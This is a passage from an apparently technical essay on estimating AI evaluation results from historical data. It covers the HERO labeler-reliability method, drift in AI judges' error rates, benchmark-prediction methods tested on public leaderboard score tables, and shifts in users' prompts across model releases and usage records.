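The score is positive if the verdicts point to a defect. In the three-labeler example, it is about 4.9 for an object that all three flagged and −1.2 for one that nobody flagged. Step 1 finds the $\mu$ at which the scores average zero. Step 2 instead solves

$$\frac1n\sum_i\psi_i(\mu)-\hat\gamma\,(\bar X_{\text{now}}-\bar X_{\text{past}})=0,$$

where $X$ is the covariate and $\hat\gamma$ is the slope from a regression of the current scores on it. This is the correction for fresh prompts from the previous section, applied to scores instead of outcomes. With several covariates, $\hat\gamma$ becomes a list of coefficients. Ruan and colleagues call the result HERO-2.

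To see what this step needs, let $m$ be the covariate's mean in the current population. Close to the true rate, the error of HERO-2 is approximately

$$\hat\mu-\mu\approx\frac1I\left[\frac1n\sum_i\bigl\{\psi_i(\mu)-\gamma(X_i-m)\bigr\}+\gamma\,(\bar X_{\text{past}}-m)\right],$$

where $I$ is a positive constant that measures how much the scores change with $\mu$. The sum in curly brackets averages zero, and its variance is lower than that of the scores alone by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between score and covariate. The historical average appears only in the last term. If its expected value is $m$, that term is pure noise, and it becomes negligible when $N$ is much larger than $n$. If its expected value differs from $m$, the term adds a bias that no number of current labels will remove.

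Ruan and colleagues make the stronger assumption that current and historical items are independent draws from one population, with $N$ much larger than $n$. The variance argument depends only on equal covariate means and the difference in sample size, because $\hat\gamma$ comes from the current round. However, Step 1 still requires the old error rates to hold.

### What the simulations tested

Ruan and colleagues ran a main simulation with 300 current objects, 800 historical objects and ten labelers, and a smaller one with 150 current objects, 400 historical objects and five labelers. They ran each setting 200 times. They drew a covariate for each object from a normal distribution and made defects more likely at higher values. Each labeler judged between 20% and 60% of the objects. The expert judged none of the current objects. The expert judged 5% to 10% of the historical objects in the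 main simulation and as few as 1%, or four objects, in the smaller one.

The simulated labelers had an average sensitivity of 85% but an average specificity of only 55%, so they raised false alarms on nearly half the sound objects. With a true defect rate of about 48% in the main simulation, these averages imply yes answers on about 64% of objects. Majority vote ignores historical expert labels, so adding more of them could not reduce its bias. Counting agreement with the expert worked with enough expert labels but was unstable with few. HERO-1 remained accurate even with few expert labels, and HERO-2 reduced the spread further, especially when the covariate predicted defects well.

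A second experiment made the labelers more unequal while keeping their average reliability the same. The standard deviation of their specificities ranged from 4 points in the most uniform pool to 25 points in the most varied. Majority vote performed worse as the differences grew, and HERO-2 had the lowest total error of the five methods compared.

These results support HERO under the conditions Ruan and colleagues simulated. Historical and current objects came from the same distribution and had the same labelers, whose error rates did not change and whose errors were independent. The simulations therefore did not include prompt drift or relationship change. They did test whether HERO can learn reliabilities from few expert labels, which is difficult even without those changes. They also suggest that Step 2 can help without an enormous $N$, since $N$ was only 2.7 times $n$ in both settings.

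### The defect study

The company's defect data are closer to HERO's intended use, because the two rounds came from successive versions of a model. Ruan and colleagues repeated the analysis on resampled data 100 times and compared the estimates with the expert's rate. They included Dawid-Skene, a standard method that estimates the defect rate and the labelers' reliability together from the current silver labels alone. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

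| Method | Mean estimate | Absolute bias | Standard deviation | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 11.0 | 13.0 | 1.9 | 13.1 |
| Dawid-Skene | 12.0 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 12.3 |
| Simple counts from past expert labels | 6.9 | 17.1 | 12.1 | 20.9 |
| HERO-1 | 30.2 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| HERO-2 | 28.8 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 8.0 |

The estimates and biases imply a reference rate of 24%. Majority vote very consistently gave less than half that rate, while HERO overestimated it but came closer. Simple counts did worst, which is unsurprising given about 16 shared objects per labeler.

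The 24% reference rate is itself uncertain. The expert judged only a tenth of the objects, so if the rate comes from the expert's labels for the newer version, it is based on about 53 objects and has a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. Majority vote would be closer than HERO-2 to the true rate if that rate were below 19.9%, and HERO-1 would be closer than HERO-2 if it were above 29.5%. Both thresholds are within one standard error of 24%. The study gives reasonable evidence that majority vote misses many defects, but it can't establish how much better HERO is or that Step 2 reduced the bias.

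The error is also large compared with the error from a few current expert labels. A random sample of about 29 expert labels would have the same total error as HERO-2 if the true rate is 24%. Even if all of HERO-2's measured bias came from the reference, 45 expert labels would match its standard deviation of 6.4 points. An organisation in this position would do about as well by having its expert judge 50 of the new objects and averaging the results. HERO makes more sense if no expert is available for the new round, or if many earlier rounds have established the labelers' error rates.

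Across the two case studies, Ruan and colleagues report that Step 2 reduced the standard deviation by roughly 5% to 10%. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it fell by about 10% to 19%. If variance shrinks in proportion to the number of labelled objects, an organisation could reach the old precision with 10% to 19% fewer objects. In the defect study, the standard deviation fell from 7.0 to 6.4 points. By the same calculation, 445 objects would then give the precision that previously required 532, saving 87 objects or 261 silver labels. The saving would be larger if much of the variance came from poorly known error rates, which labelling more new objects would not improve. These estimates all assume that the reported fall in standard deviation is accurate.

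### GPT-5's verdict as the covariate

In the defect study, the covariate was GPT-5's verdict on each object, and its average can fall simply because the newer version has fewer defects. We can work out how much harm this does. Suppose GPT-5 keeps the same sensitivity and specificity for both versions, as Step 1 assumes of the human labelers, and its errors are independent of theirs. If the true defect rate changes by $\Delta$, GPT-5's share of yes verdicts changes by $J\Delta$. Step 2 multiplies this by $b$, the difference in defect rate between the objects GPT-5 flags and those it passes, and subtracts the result. The product $bJ$ is the squared correlation between GPT-5's verdict and the expert's, $\rho^2$. The estimate therefore moves by

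$$-bJ\Delta=-\rho^2\Delta.$$

Suppose 30% of the older version's objects and 20% of the newer version's have defects, and GPT-5 has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. GPT-5 then flags 31% of the old objects and 24% of the new ones. Among the new objects, 66.7% of the flagged ones and 5.3% of the passed ones are defective, so $b$ is 0.614. Step 2 multiplies $b$ by the 7-point difference in flag rates and adds the resulting 4.3 points, giving an estimate of 24.3% instead of 20%. The estimated improvement is therefore 5.7 points instead of 10, which is 43% too small.

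A more accurate AI judge makes this worse. When its verdicts are closer to the expert's, Step 2 removes more variance and hides more of the improvement. If GPT-5 agreed with the expert on every object, Step 2 would return the older version's defect rate.

There is some evidence of a shift in the company's data. In theory Step 2 should leave the average estimate nearly unchanged, but the mean fell from 30.2% to 28.8%. If the step only removed noise, the two means over 100 repetitions would differ by about 0.3 points by chance. The 1.4-point fall would make sense if GPT-5 had flagged more of the newer version's objects than of the older version's, although the curvature of the score equation may also contribute. The fall reduced the measured bias because HERO-1 was above the reference, and would have increased it if HERO-1 had been too low.

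Ruan and colleagues do not compare GPT-5's average verdict in the two rounds, which would show how large the gap was. They also do not say what each repetition redrew or whether it recalculated the older version's average, which affects how to read the lower standard deviation. Both rounds had 532 prompts, and with independent samples of equal size, the noise in the old average would cancel the whole gain in precision. If the repetitions kept that average fixed, they left this noise out. HERO's formula for confidence intervals also ignores uncertainty in the labelers' error rates because it assumes that $N$ is much larger than $n$. That assumption does not hold here, so the intervals would be too narrow.

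### The safety study

The second case study used 2,046 prompts and eleven labelers, four to seven of whom judged each object for safety violations. An expert judged a random 80% of the objects, about 1,640, so the reference is far more reliable than in the defect study. The historical round covered one safety dimension, or type of policy violation, and the current round covered another. HERO had lower bias and total error than the other methods.

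This tests whether reliability carries over from one question to another when the model version stays the same. It may be a harder test of Step 1 than a new version would be, since someone who recognises one type of violation may not recognise another. HERO's success suggests that part of a labeler's reliability, perhaps care or strictness, applies to both questions. AI judges may be less consistent across questions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which studied how severely language models grade essays, warns against assuming that an offset measured on one rubric will hold on another.

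The covariates were word frequencies in the prompts, with more weight on words that few prompts contain. A change in the model can't affect these, so they avoid the problem with GPT-5's verdicts. But if both evaluations covered all 2,046 prompts, as Ruan and colleagues' description suggests, the average word frequencies would be identical and Step 2 would change nothing. The reduction they report would then depend on the repetitions using different samples of prompts for the two rounds. Such samples differ only by chance, so the study would not test how well Step 2 works when prompts drift.

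### Whether a labeler's reliability carries over

Ruan and colleagues state that their method requires labeler reliability to transfer to the current task and the shared covariates to have comparable distributions in the two periods. They consider these requirements mild but acknowledge that some evaluations may not meet them.

Small departures can matter, though. In the three-labeler example, suppose each labeler's specificity falls from 90% to 85% on the new version's objects. If the true rate is still 20%, HERO-1 with the old error rates would estimate 25.1%, while majority vote would give 18.9%. HERO-1 overestimates because it counts the labelers' extra false alarms as defects.

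The effect is easiest to calculate for one labeler. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, shows that using the old version's error rates gives an error of

$$\frac{\mu\,\Delta\alpha-(1-\mu)\,\Delta\beta}{J_{\text{old}}},$$

where $\Delta\alpha$ and $\Delta\beta$ are the changes in sensitivity and specificity. For labeler B, with an index of 0.4, the fall of 5 points in specificity leads to an estimate of 30%. Without any correction, B's share of yes answers would have been 22%, much closer to the truth.

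A lower defect rate does not by itself change sensitivity or specificity, because each is calculated from only one class of objects. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) uses this independence to argue for choosing AI judges by the average of the two. But as Li points out, the paper's analysis assumes that the judges' error rates are stable across the models being compared, and a new model version often changes more than the defect rate.

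Medical researchers call one such change the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models disease as a score and counts people above a fixed threshold as ill. In this model, sensitivity falls and specificity rises when the whole population becomes healthier. If a developer removes the obvious defects and leaves the subtle ones, labelers may also miss more of what remains. Lower sensitivity and higher specificity both reduce the number of yes answers, so the old error rates would make the new version look better than it is. If labeler B's sensitivity fell from 50% to 40%, for example, a true rate of 20% would be estimated as 15%.

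People also miss more targets when targets are rare. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of visual searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Training does not remove the problem; *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists and US airport screeners are susceptible too. The effect is probably smaller at the company's defect rate of about 24%, but it could matter for rare safety violations.

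Reliability can even change within a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which each person classified 200 images in order. For 18 people, a small minority, accuracy fell by more than 10 points from the first half to the second. Some of them failed the attention checks, so a company could screen those people out.

The evidence on AI judges is much more direct. Li took 35 coding agents (language models that fix software problems), formed 20 pairs of successive versions and asked three AI judges whether each proposed fix worked. The judges' estimates of the score difference between versions were off by an average of 3.8 points, compared with software test results. Correcting the newer version's score with the judges' error rates on the older version raised the average error to 19.5 points and made the estimate worse in 59 of 60 cases.

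Some of that increase is noise, because dividing by a small index also magnifies sampling error, and these judges had typical indices of only 0.19 to 0.38. The correction multiplied the error by 1.7 for simulated judges whose errors did not depend on the version and by 5.2 for the real judges, so changing error rates account for a good part of the increase. On a smaller set of fixes that Claude Opus 5.5 also judged, the correction raised Opus's error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points. The judges in Li's data also accepted more of the failed fixes when they came from a stronger agent, which resembles labelers overlooking the subtler defects of a better version.

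Fiedler found an even larger distortion when two models shared one set of judge error rates. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. But the raw verdicts of two AI judges put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, and correcting them with the shared error rates increased these false deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with indices of 0.09 and 0.18, against 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives one reason why a judge's reliability depends on the model it assesses. A judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, especially from a model by the same provider. The paper recommends calibrating every model-judge pair on ground-truth data.

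None of these studies measured human labelers judging successive versions, which HERO-1 relies on, and several labelers with known histories should be more robust than one weak AI judge. But Li describes a cause of changing reliability that could also affect people. In a customer-service test, the instructions prohibited agents from using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. The official score did not penalize violations, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, did in many of its verdicts. On retail tasks, it rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better than Claude, although GPT-4o was 9 points worse by the official score. A human labeler who objected to a new habit that the expert ignored would make the same kind of error, and the labeler's record on the old version would not reveal it.

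## Replays of public score tables: predicting a new model from old ones

Past rounds contain information about the prompts as well as the labelers. Nearly every model fails on some prompts, while only weak models fail on others. A score table records this pattern, with a row for each earlier model and a column for each prompt. If a new model's scores follow the same pattern, an evaluator can run it on a few prompts and use the table to predict its average score on the full set.

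Public leaderboards have released score tables covering hundreds of language models, so researchers can test such predictions by replay. They treat one model in the table as new, reveal its scores on a few prompts and predict its full average. The table contains the true average, so they can measure the error exactly. Every model is scored on the same prompts, which rules out prompt drift, so if old scores mislead in a replay, the cause is a relationship change.

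### Clustering, item response theory and regression

Vivek and colleagues proposed the Anchor Points method in 2024. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) describes it as grouping questions on which earlier models had similar patterns of success, then picking the most central question in each group. The new model answers only these central questions, and each answer counts in proportion to the size of its group. If a question represents 40 of 1,000 questions, a right answer adds 4 percentage points to the predicted score.

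Item response theory instead estimates an ability for each model. Unlike the Rasch model, the two-parameter version lets a gain in ability raise the odds of success more on some questions than on others. It gives the probability that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly as

$$p_{i,m}=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_i\theta_m+\beta_i)}.$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones, and $\beta_i$ helps set the question's difficulty. A model whose ability is $\beta_i/\alpha_i$ has a 50% chance of success.

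If a question has $\alpha$ = 1.5 and $\beta$ = 1.5, a model with an ability of 0 has an 18% chance of answering it correctly, since $1/(1+e^{1.5})$ is about 0.18. The chance rises to 50% at an ability of 1 and 82% at an ability of 2.

The evaluator first fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for every question using the earlier models' results. The new model then answers a few questions, and the evaluator finds the ability that makes those answers most probable. The formula gives the new model's chance of success on every other question, and these chances replace the missing scores. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reported that 100 curated questions were enough for an accurate estimate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions.

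One of the tinyBenchmarks methods, gp-IRT, averages this prediction with a second one. It groups the questions by their fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and weights the new model's answers by group size, as Anchor Points does. The weight on the second prediction is

$$\lambda=\frac{b^2}{b^2+\sigma^2/4n},$$

where $b$ is the typical error of the item response prediction, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the question scores and $n$ is the number of questions answered. The evaluator estimates $b$ by holding out some of the earlier models.

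Regression predicts a new model's full average without a theory of ability. Each earlier model supplies one data point, with its scores on the chosen questions as inputs and its full average as the output. The evaluator fits a weight for each question and applies those weights to the new model's scores. Ridge regression, the usual choice, penalises large weights because there are often more questions than models.

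An evaluator can also run the regression across questions. *Learning More from Less* (2026) calculates the share of earlier models that answered each question correctly. It then fits a curve from that share to the new model's answers on some questions and uses the curve to predict its answers on the rest. Because the fit uses the new model's answers, it can capture a pattern that no earlier model had.

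Most of these methods need every earlier model to have answered every question. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) allows the earlier models to have answered different questions.

### Predicting models that resemble the old ones

Bowyer and colleagues used score tables from two public leaderboards, the Open LLM Leaderboard (448 models on seven tests) and HELM-Lite (up to 83 models on six). From each table they drew 15, 30 or 50 source models, spread over the whole range of scores, and treated the others as new. The methods could use all of the source models' scores, but only 5%, 10% or 15% of each new model's answers. The researchers repeated everything with five random splits.

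Their own method first selects questions with an algorithm called minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), which favours questions that are informative about a model's full average but overlap little with one another. It then applies a form of ridge regression that also includes terms for pairs of questions, so that answering both correctly can count for more or less than the two answers would separately.

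With 30 source models and 10% of the questions, mRMR had a root mean squared error of 1.9 on the Open LLM Leaderboard tests. The average of a random sample of the same size had an error of 3.5. Bowyer and colleagues don't give a unit for these errors, but their size fits percentage points. A random sample would need about 27% of the questions to match mRMR's accuracy, according to the formula for sampling from a finite archive.

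The source models did not have to come from the same developer as the new one. In another experiment, Bowyer and colleagues removed a whole model family from the source models and predicted only that family's scores. They repeated this for five families, including Qwen, which had 58 or 59 models. The error for mRMR was 1.92 points, compared with 1.90 for ordinary splits of the same six tests.

The number of source models mattered more. With too few, mRMR could not identify the most informative questions, and gp-IRT had the lowest errors. This is a problem for an organisation that has only a few earlier versions of its own model. On summarisation tasks with graded scores, mRMR did not consistently beat a brute-force search through 10,000 random sets of questions.

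An earlier study, *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025), found similar gains from regression when it compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. It used a random 75% of the models as sources and revealed each remaining model's answers to only 50 questions. The average error was 4.8 points for a plain random sample, 3.3 for gp-IRT and 2.9 for ridge regression on 50 randomly chosen questions. Picking the best of 10,000 random sets of questions lowered the ridge regression error only to 2.7, so most of the gain came from the regression rather than from careful selection of questions.

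Zhang and colleagues also write that random sampling outperforms every other method if it gets twice as many questions, but their averages do not support this. Random sampling with 100 questions missed by 3.3 points on average, more than ridge regression did with 50.

### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

A random split puts strong and weak models among both the source models and the models to be predicted, but an evaluator of a new flagship model may have only weaker models to learn from. Bowyer and colleagues simulated this on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They drew 30 source models from the bottom 50% or bottom 70% of each test's ranking and predicted the scores of the top 30%.

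The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points, with 10% of the questions revealed. AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) predicts the missing scores, then corrects the estimate using the residuals from a random sample of the new model's answers.

| Method | Sources resemble new models | Sources from bottom 70% | Sources from bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR with regression on pairs | 1.9 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
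| Best of 10,000 random sets, same regression | 2.3 | 8.5 | 11.2 |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 | 10.1 | 11.7 |
| gp-IRT | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Average of a random sample | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| AIPW | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The method that was most accurate for similar models now had about three times the error of a plain random sample. Bowyer and colleagues conclude that random sampling beat every structured method except AIPW, and their averages support this on all four measures of error and ranking. Random sampling's lead over gp-IRT is less certain. With sources from the bottom half, the 95% intervals for the two methods' errors overlap, at 3.9 to 4.7 points for gp-IRT and 3.5 to 4.1 for random sampling.

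The intervals for random sampling and AIPW also overlap. Even taking the averages at face value, AIPW's advantage is small. With sources from the bottom half, a random sample of about 11% of the questions would have been as accurate as AIPW with 10%.

mRMR also ranked the new models less accurately than random sampling when the source models came from the bottom half. It put 24% of pairs in the wrong order in that case, compared with 8% when the source models resembled the new ones. Random sampling got about 12% wrong in both cases.

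mRMR's errors also look more like consistent bias than noise. With sources from the bottom half, its mean absolute error was 10.5 points, close to its root mean squared error of 11.4, which happens when most predictions miss by a similar amount. The predictions were probably too low, because even with ordinary splits the method tended to underestimate the best models.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on all 19 benchmarks, using the bottom half of the models to predict the top 30%. With 50 questions, ridge regression missed by 13.6 points on average, compared with 4.6 for random sampling and 4.7 for gp-IRT. The regression that searched 10,000 sets had been the most accurate under random splits, but here it did worse than random sampling on every benchmark. AIPW missed by 4.0 points and beat random sampling on 18 of the 19.

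Revealing 200 answers instead of 50 reduced regression's error only from 13.6 points to 11.1, while the error of random sampling fell from 4.6 to 2.0. AIPW's error was also 2.0 with 200 answers, so its advantage over random sampling had almost disappeared.

### Why the old pattern fails for a stronger model

A question that separates weak models may not separate strong ones. The question with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of 1.5 separates models with abilities of 0 and 2 well, because their chances of success are 18% and 82%. Models with abilities of 4 and 6 have chances of 98.9% and 99.9%, so both will almost certainly get it right. In item response theory, a question's information about a model's ability is $\alpha^2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's chance of success. By this measure, the question is 23 times as informative at an ability of 1 as at an ability of 4.

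This is a particular problem for mRMR, which tends to select questions of medium difficulty. If the source models are weak, those questions may be easy for the new model. Bowyer and colleagues warn against using their selected questions for models much better or worse than the source models, because such models may pass or fail all of them. They found that gp-IRT picks questions more representative of the whole test, which may be why it lost less accuracy.

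Questions that every weak model fails cause a different problem. Suppose a test has 600 easy and 400 hard questions, and no source model has solved a hard one. Each source model's average over the full test is then 0.6 times its success rate on the easy questions. The new model answers 95% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones correctly, so its true score is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 50, or 77%.

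Regression would predict 57%. Every source model scores zero on the hard questions, so those questions can't explain differences between the source models and get no weight. The new model therefore gets no credit for solving half of them. If the new model answered every question on the test correctly, the prediction would be 20 points too low.

Anchor Points would put all 400 hard questions in one group because the source models' scores on them are identical. A single question would then represent 40% of the test. Even with a perfect estimate for the easy part, the method would predict 97% if the new model solved that question and 57% if it did not.

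More source models would probably help here, since some of them might solve a few hard questions and split the group. That could explain why Anchor Points had a mean absolute error of 9.0 points in Bowyer and colleagues' test, with 30 source models from the bottom half, but only 5.6 in Zhang and colleagues' test, where half of all the models were sources.

Item response theory has trouble with the same questions. If every source model fails a question, its difficulty could be anywhere above a certain level, and the data barely constrain $\alpha$. The weight $\lambda$ in gp-IRT, like the one in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, comes from earlier models, so it offers limited protection. If the item response prediction was typically off by 2 points for those models, the variance of question scores is 0.2 and the new model answers 100 questions, then $\lambda$ is 44%. If the prediction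 is off by 8 points for a stronger model, $\lambda$ should be 93%, but an evaluator who has only the earlier models' errors would still use 44%.

A random sample of 50 questions avoids these problems. It would contain about 20 hard questions, and the new model would get credit for every one it solved. The standard error would be about 6 points, which is large but much smaller than the regression's 20-point bias.

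Zhang and colleagues checked more directly whether errors depend on how closely the new model resembles the old ones. For two models, let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, and let $c_{\text{exp}}$ be the share expected if their successes were independent. They define similarity as

$$\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Two versions might score 80% and 82% on 1,000 questions and have the same result on 846 of them. If their results were independent, we would expect them to match on 69.2% of questions, so their similarity is (0.846 − 0.692)/(1 − 0.692), or 0.5.

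For almost every method except random sampling, errors were larger when the new model was less similar to the source models. For ridge regression, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. AIPW showed the same pattern because its variance falls little when predictions are poor. On ImageNet, an image-recognition test, AIPW with 50 questions was more accurate on average than random sampling with 100, but less accurate for the models that least resembled the sources.

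### How well a replay imitates a new release

In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 papers on making evaluations smaller and classified 26 as relying mainly on earlier models' responses. They write that the advantage of such methods may shrink after a large improvement in models, and that random sampling can then remain competitive. In discussing these methods, they cite only Zhang and colleagues for this point. They also found the experiments too different to combine quantitatively, so the survey doesn't show how many of the 26 methods would fail on stronger models.

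Bowyer and colleagues' results add some support, since they tested a new method and a different number of source models. But they used score tables that Zhang and colleagues had processed, and the two studies share many models and questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between studies with separate data. I would expect similar failures elsewhere because the cause is general, though their size will vary with the test and the gap between models.

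The result of a replay depends largely on how the models are split into old and new. After a random split, the source models usually include some that are better than the model treated as new, whereas someone evaluating a record-breaking release has no better models to learn from. Learning from the bottom half and predicting the top 30% removes that advantage, but it may be too harsh a test for a minor upgrade. When Zhang and colleagues limited the ImageNet source models to those below 80% accuracy, ridge regression still beat random sampling for new models similar to the sources, but its predictions were much worse for better ones. *BayesAME* (2026) deliberately leaves a gap between old and new models. It treats the ten best models as new, discards the next 20% and learns only from the models below them.

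These splits all sort models by score rather than release date. A small recent model may score lower than a large old one, so the source models can include some released after the model they help to predict. An organisation with complete scores for its own successive versions could instead replay them in release order, predicting each version from its predecessors. It would get only one test per release, but each would involve the kind of improvement the organisation's developers actually make.

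Bowyer and colleagues intend their method mainly for checkpoints during training and for experiments away from the frontier, where source models can represent the new ones well. Ling and colleagues recommend testing any reduced set of questions on newly released models and refreshing it when it no longer separates them. Even a replay in order of release uses fixed prompts, so it can't test the risk that users' requests will change.

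## How users' prompts change: an experiment and usage records

After a new release, people may ask for different things, or for the same things in different words. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) studied the wording in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They gave each of 3,750 people one of two tasks with OpenAI image generators and collected nearly 37,000 prompts. In December 2023, 1,893 people each tried to copy one of 15 target images. In mid-2025, another 1,857 each designed a logo from one of 15 short briefs, such as a brewery logo that had to include a pine tree, hops and barley. Everyone had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, with an $8 bonus for the top fifth of participants.

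The researchers randomly assigned each participant to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting every prompt before the image model received it. They did not tell participants which one they had. Any systematic difference between the groups' prompts therefore came from the model rather than the people.

In both tasks, people using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts about 24% to 25% longer than people using DALL-E 2. They also reworked their earlier prompts more often instead of starting again. Nouns and adjectives made up almost the same share of the text in both groups, which suggests that the extra words were descriptive rather than padding.

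### Separating the model from the prompts

DALL-E 3's users got better images than DALL-E 2's users, but they had both a better model and different prompts. To separate the two effects, Jahani and colleagues reran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 and called the improvement the model effect. They then compared those results with DALL-E 3's images from its own users' prompts and called the difference the prompting effect.

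The researchers used a neural network called CLIP to measure how similar each copy was to its target, and averaged the scores over ten images per prompt. Logos have no correct answer, so a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, picked the better of two logos in nearly 21 million comparisons. The researchers converted the results into a strength score for each logo.

| | Image copying (similarity) | Logo design (strength) |
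|---|---|---|
| Total gain from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 | 0.8075 |
| Model effect | 0.0084 (51%) | 0.748 (92.7%) |
| Prompting effect | 0.0079 (48%) | 0.0577 (7.2%) |

The even split for image copying is an imprecise estimate. The prompting effect has a p-value of 0.024, which implies a standard error of about 0.0035. A 95% interval would run from roughly 0.001 to 0.015, or from 6% to 90% of the total gain. For logos, the prompting effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

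The split also depends on which change we count first, as does any division between mix and relationship. Jahani and colleagues also replayed prompts written for DALL-E 3 on DALL-E 2, and the score changed by only 0.0020, well within the range of chance. If we count the change in prompts first, it accounts for at most 12% of the gain in image copying. A detailed prompt helps only if the model can follow the details, so much of the gain came from the combination of the better model and the longer prompts.

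### What a frozen prompt set would miss

If an evaluator had saved the DALL-E 2 users' prompts for image copying and rerun them on DALL-E 3, the measured gain would have been 0.0084, about half of what DALL-E 3's own users achieved. Running the DALL-E 3 users' prompts on both models would have shown a gain of at least 0.0144. Both figures are correct for the prompts that produced them, but the saved DALL-E 2 prompts give a poor estimate of what people get from the new model once they have adjusted to it. For logos, however, the saved prompts would have captured nearly the whole gain.

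An evaluator could not have predicted this from old scores. On DALL-E 2, the longer and more detailed prompts did no better than the others, so an evaluator who applied that pattern to the new prompts would have expected the drift towards detail to change nothing. On DALL-E 3, it nearly doubled the improvement. The prompt drift mattered here because the relationship between prompts and scores had changed too.

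In the rewriting condition, GPT-4's changes to prompts removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage in image copying, probably because GPT-4 added details that weren't in the target. The changes made no clear difference to the logos. An organisation that tests users' stored prompts without the rewriting step its product uses would evaluate a different system from the one its users have.

I would be cautious about the contrast between the two tasks because the logo scores depend on a single AI judge. When Jahani and colleagues asked people to compare logos, agreement was near zero on some briefs. Better prompts may have improved the logos in ways that neither the AI nor the people detected reliably.

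The experiment also covers only one upgrade between two image models that are now old. The models had no memory of earlier attempts, and each person took part in a single short session. Current chat models can use the earlier conversation or ask what the user meant, and an agent can look up missing details in the user's files. People might write less when a model of this kind improves. Still, the experiment establishes that a change of model alone can change the prompts people write for the same goal.

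### How quickly the mix of requests changes

Outside an experiment, people's goals change as well. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the consumer version of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025.

For a yes-or-no feature like this, a rise of 20 percentage points is about 0.4 standard deviations. That is far above the break-even shift of 0.046 for anchoring 300 fresh prompts to 800 old ones.

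Shifts over much shorter periods can also exceed it. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. That rise is about 0.3 standard deviations, so a Tuesday sample would be a poor basis for estimating Saturday's results. Requests about tax were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on April 16.

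Earlier editions of the index each covered seven days, which balances weekdays and weekends but not seasons. The March 2026 edition used conversations from February 5 to 12, a period that coincided with the release of Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026). The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, down from 24% three months earlier. But Anthropic had described that 24% as a slight increase on the edition before, so usage has not become steadily more varied.

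### Language and repetition on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the replies of two anonymous models, supplies prompts for public rankings. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the share of its prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The change is larger in one of the paper's chart captions, where English falls from over 80% to nearly 50%. Mathematics, coding and conversations with several turns also became more common.

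Russian grew from 1% of prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. An evaluator could correct an old archive for this by giving its Russian prompts more weight, but this would make the estimate less precise. An archive of 5,000 prompts with the April 2023 mix would contain about 50 in Russian, and those 50 would have to carry 15.7% of the total weight. If scores vary equally in every language, the reweighted average would be only as precise as one from about 1,570 current prompts.

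The share of prompts in Chinese rose from 5–7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. For this one feature, prompts from 2023 would have represented January 2025 better than prompts from March 2024. Recent data is usually safer, but a temporary surge can make it less representative than older data.

Many individual prompts were repeated even as the mix changed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025. Removing exact and near duplicates within each month reduced the number of prompts by 20% on average. Of the prompts sent in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% if very similar prompts are counted.

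The data Chatbot Arena releases has no duplicates, so a prompt that hundreds of people sent counts only once. A sample from it will give common requests too little weight, even if every kind of request is present. Because users repeat prompts, developers who hold last month's data also have some of the prompts that will appear in next month's test.

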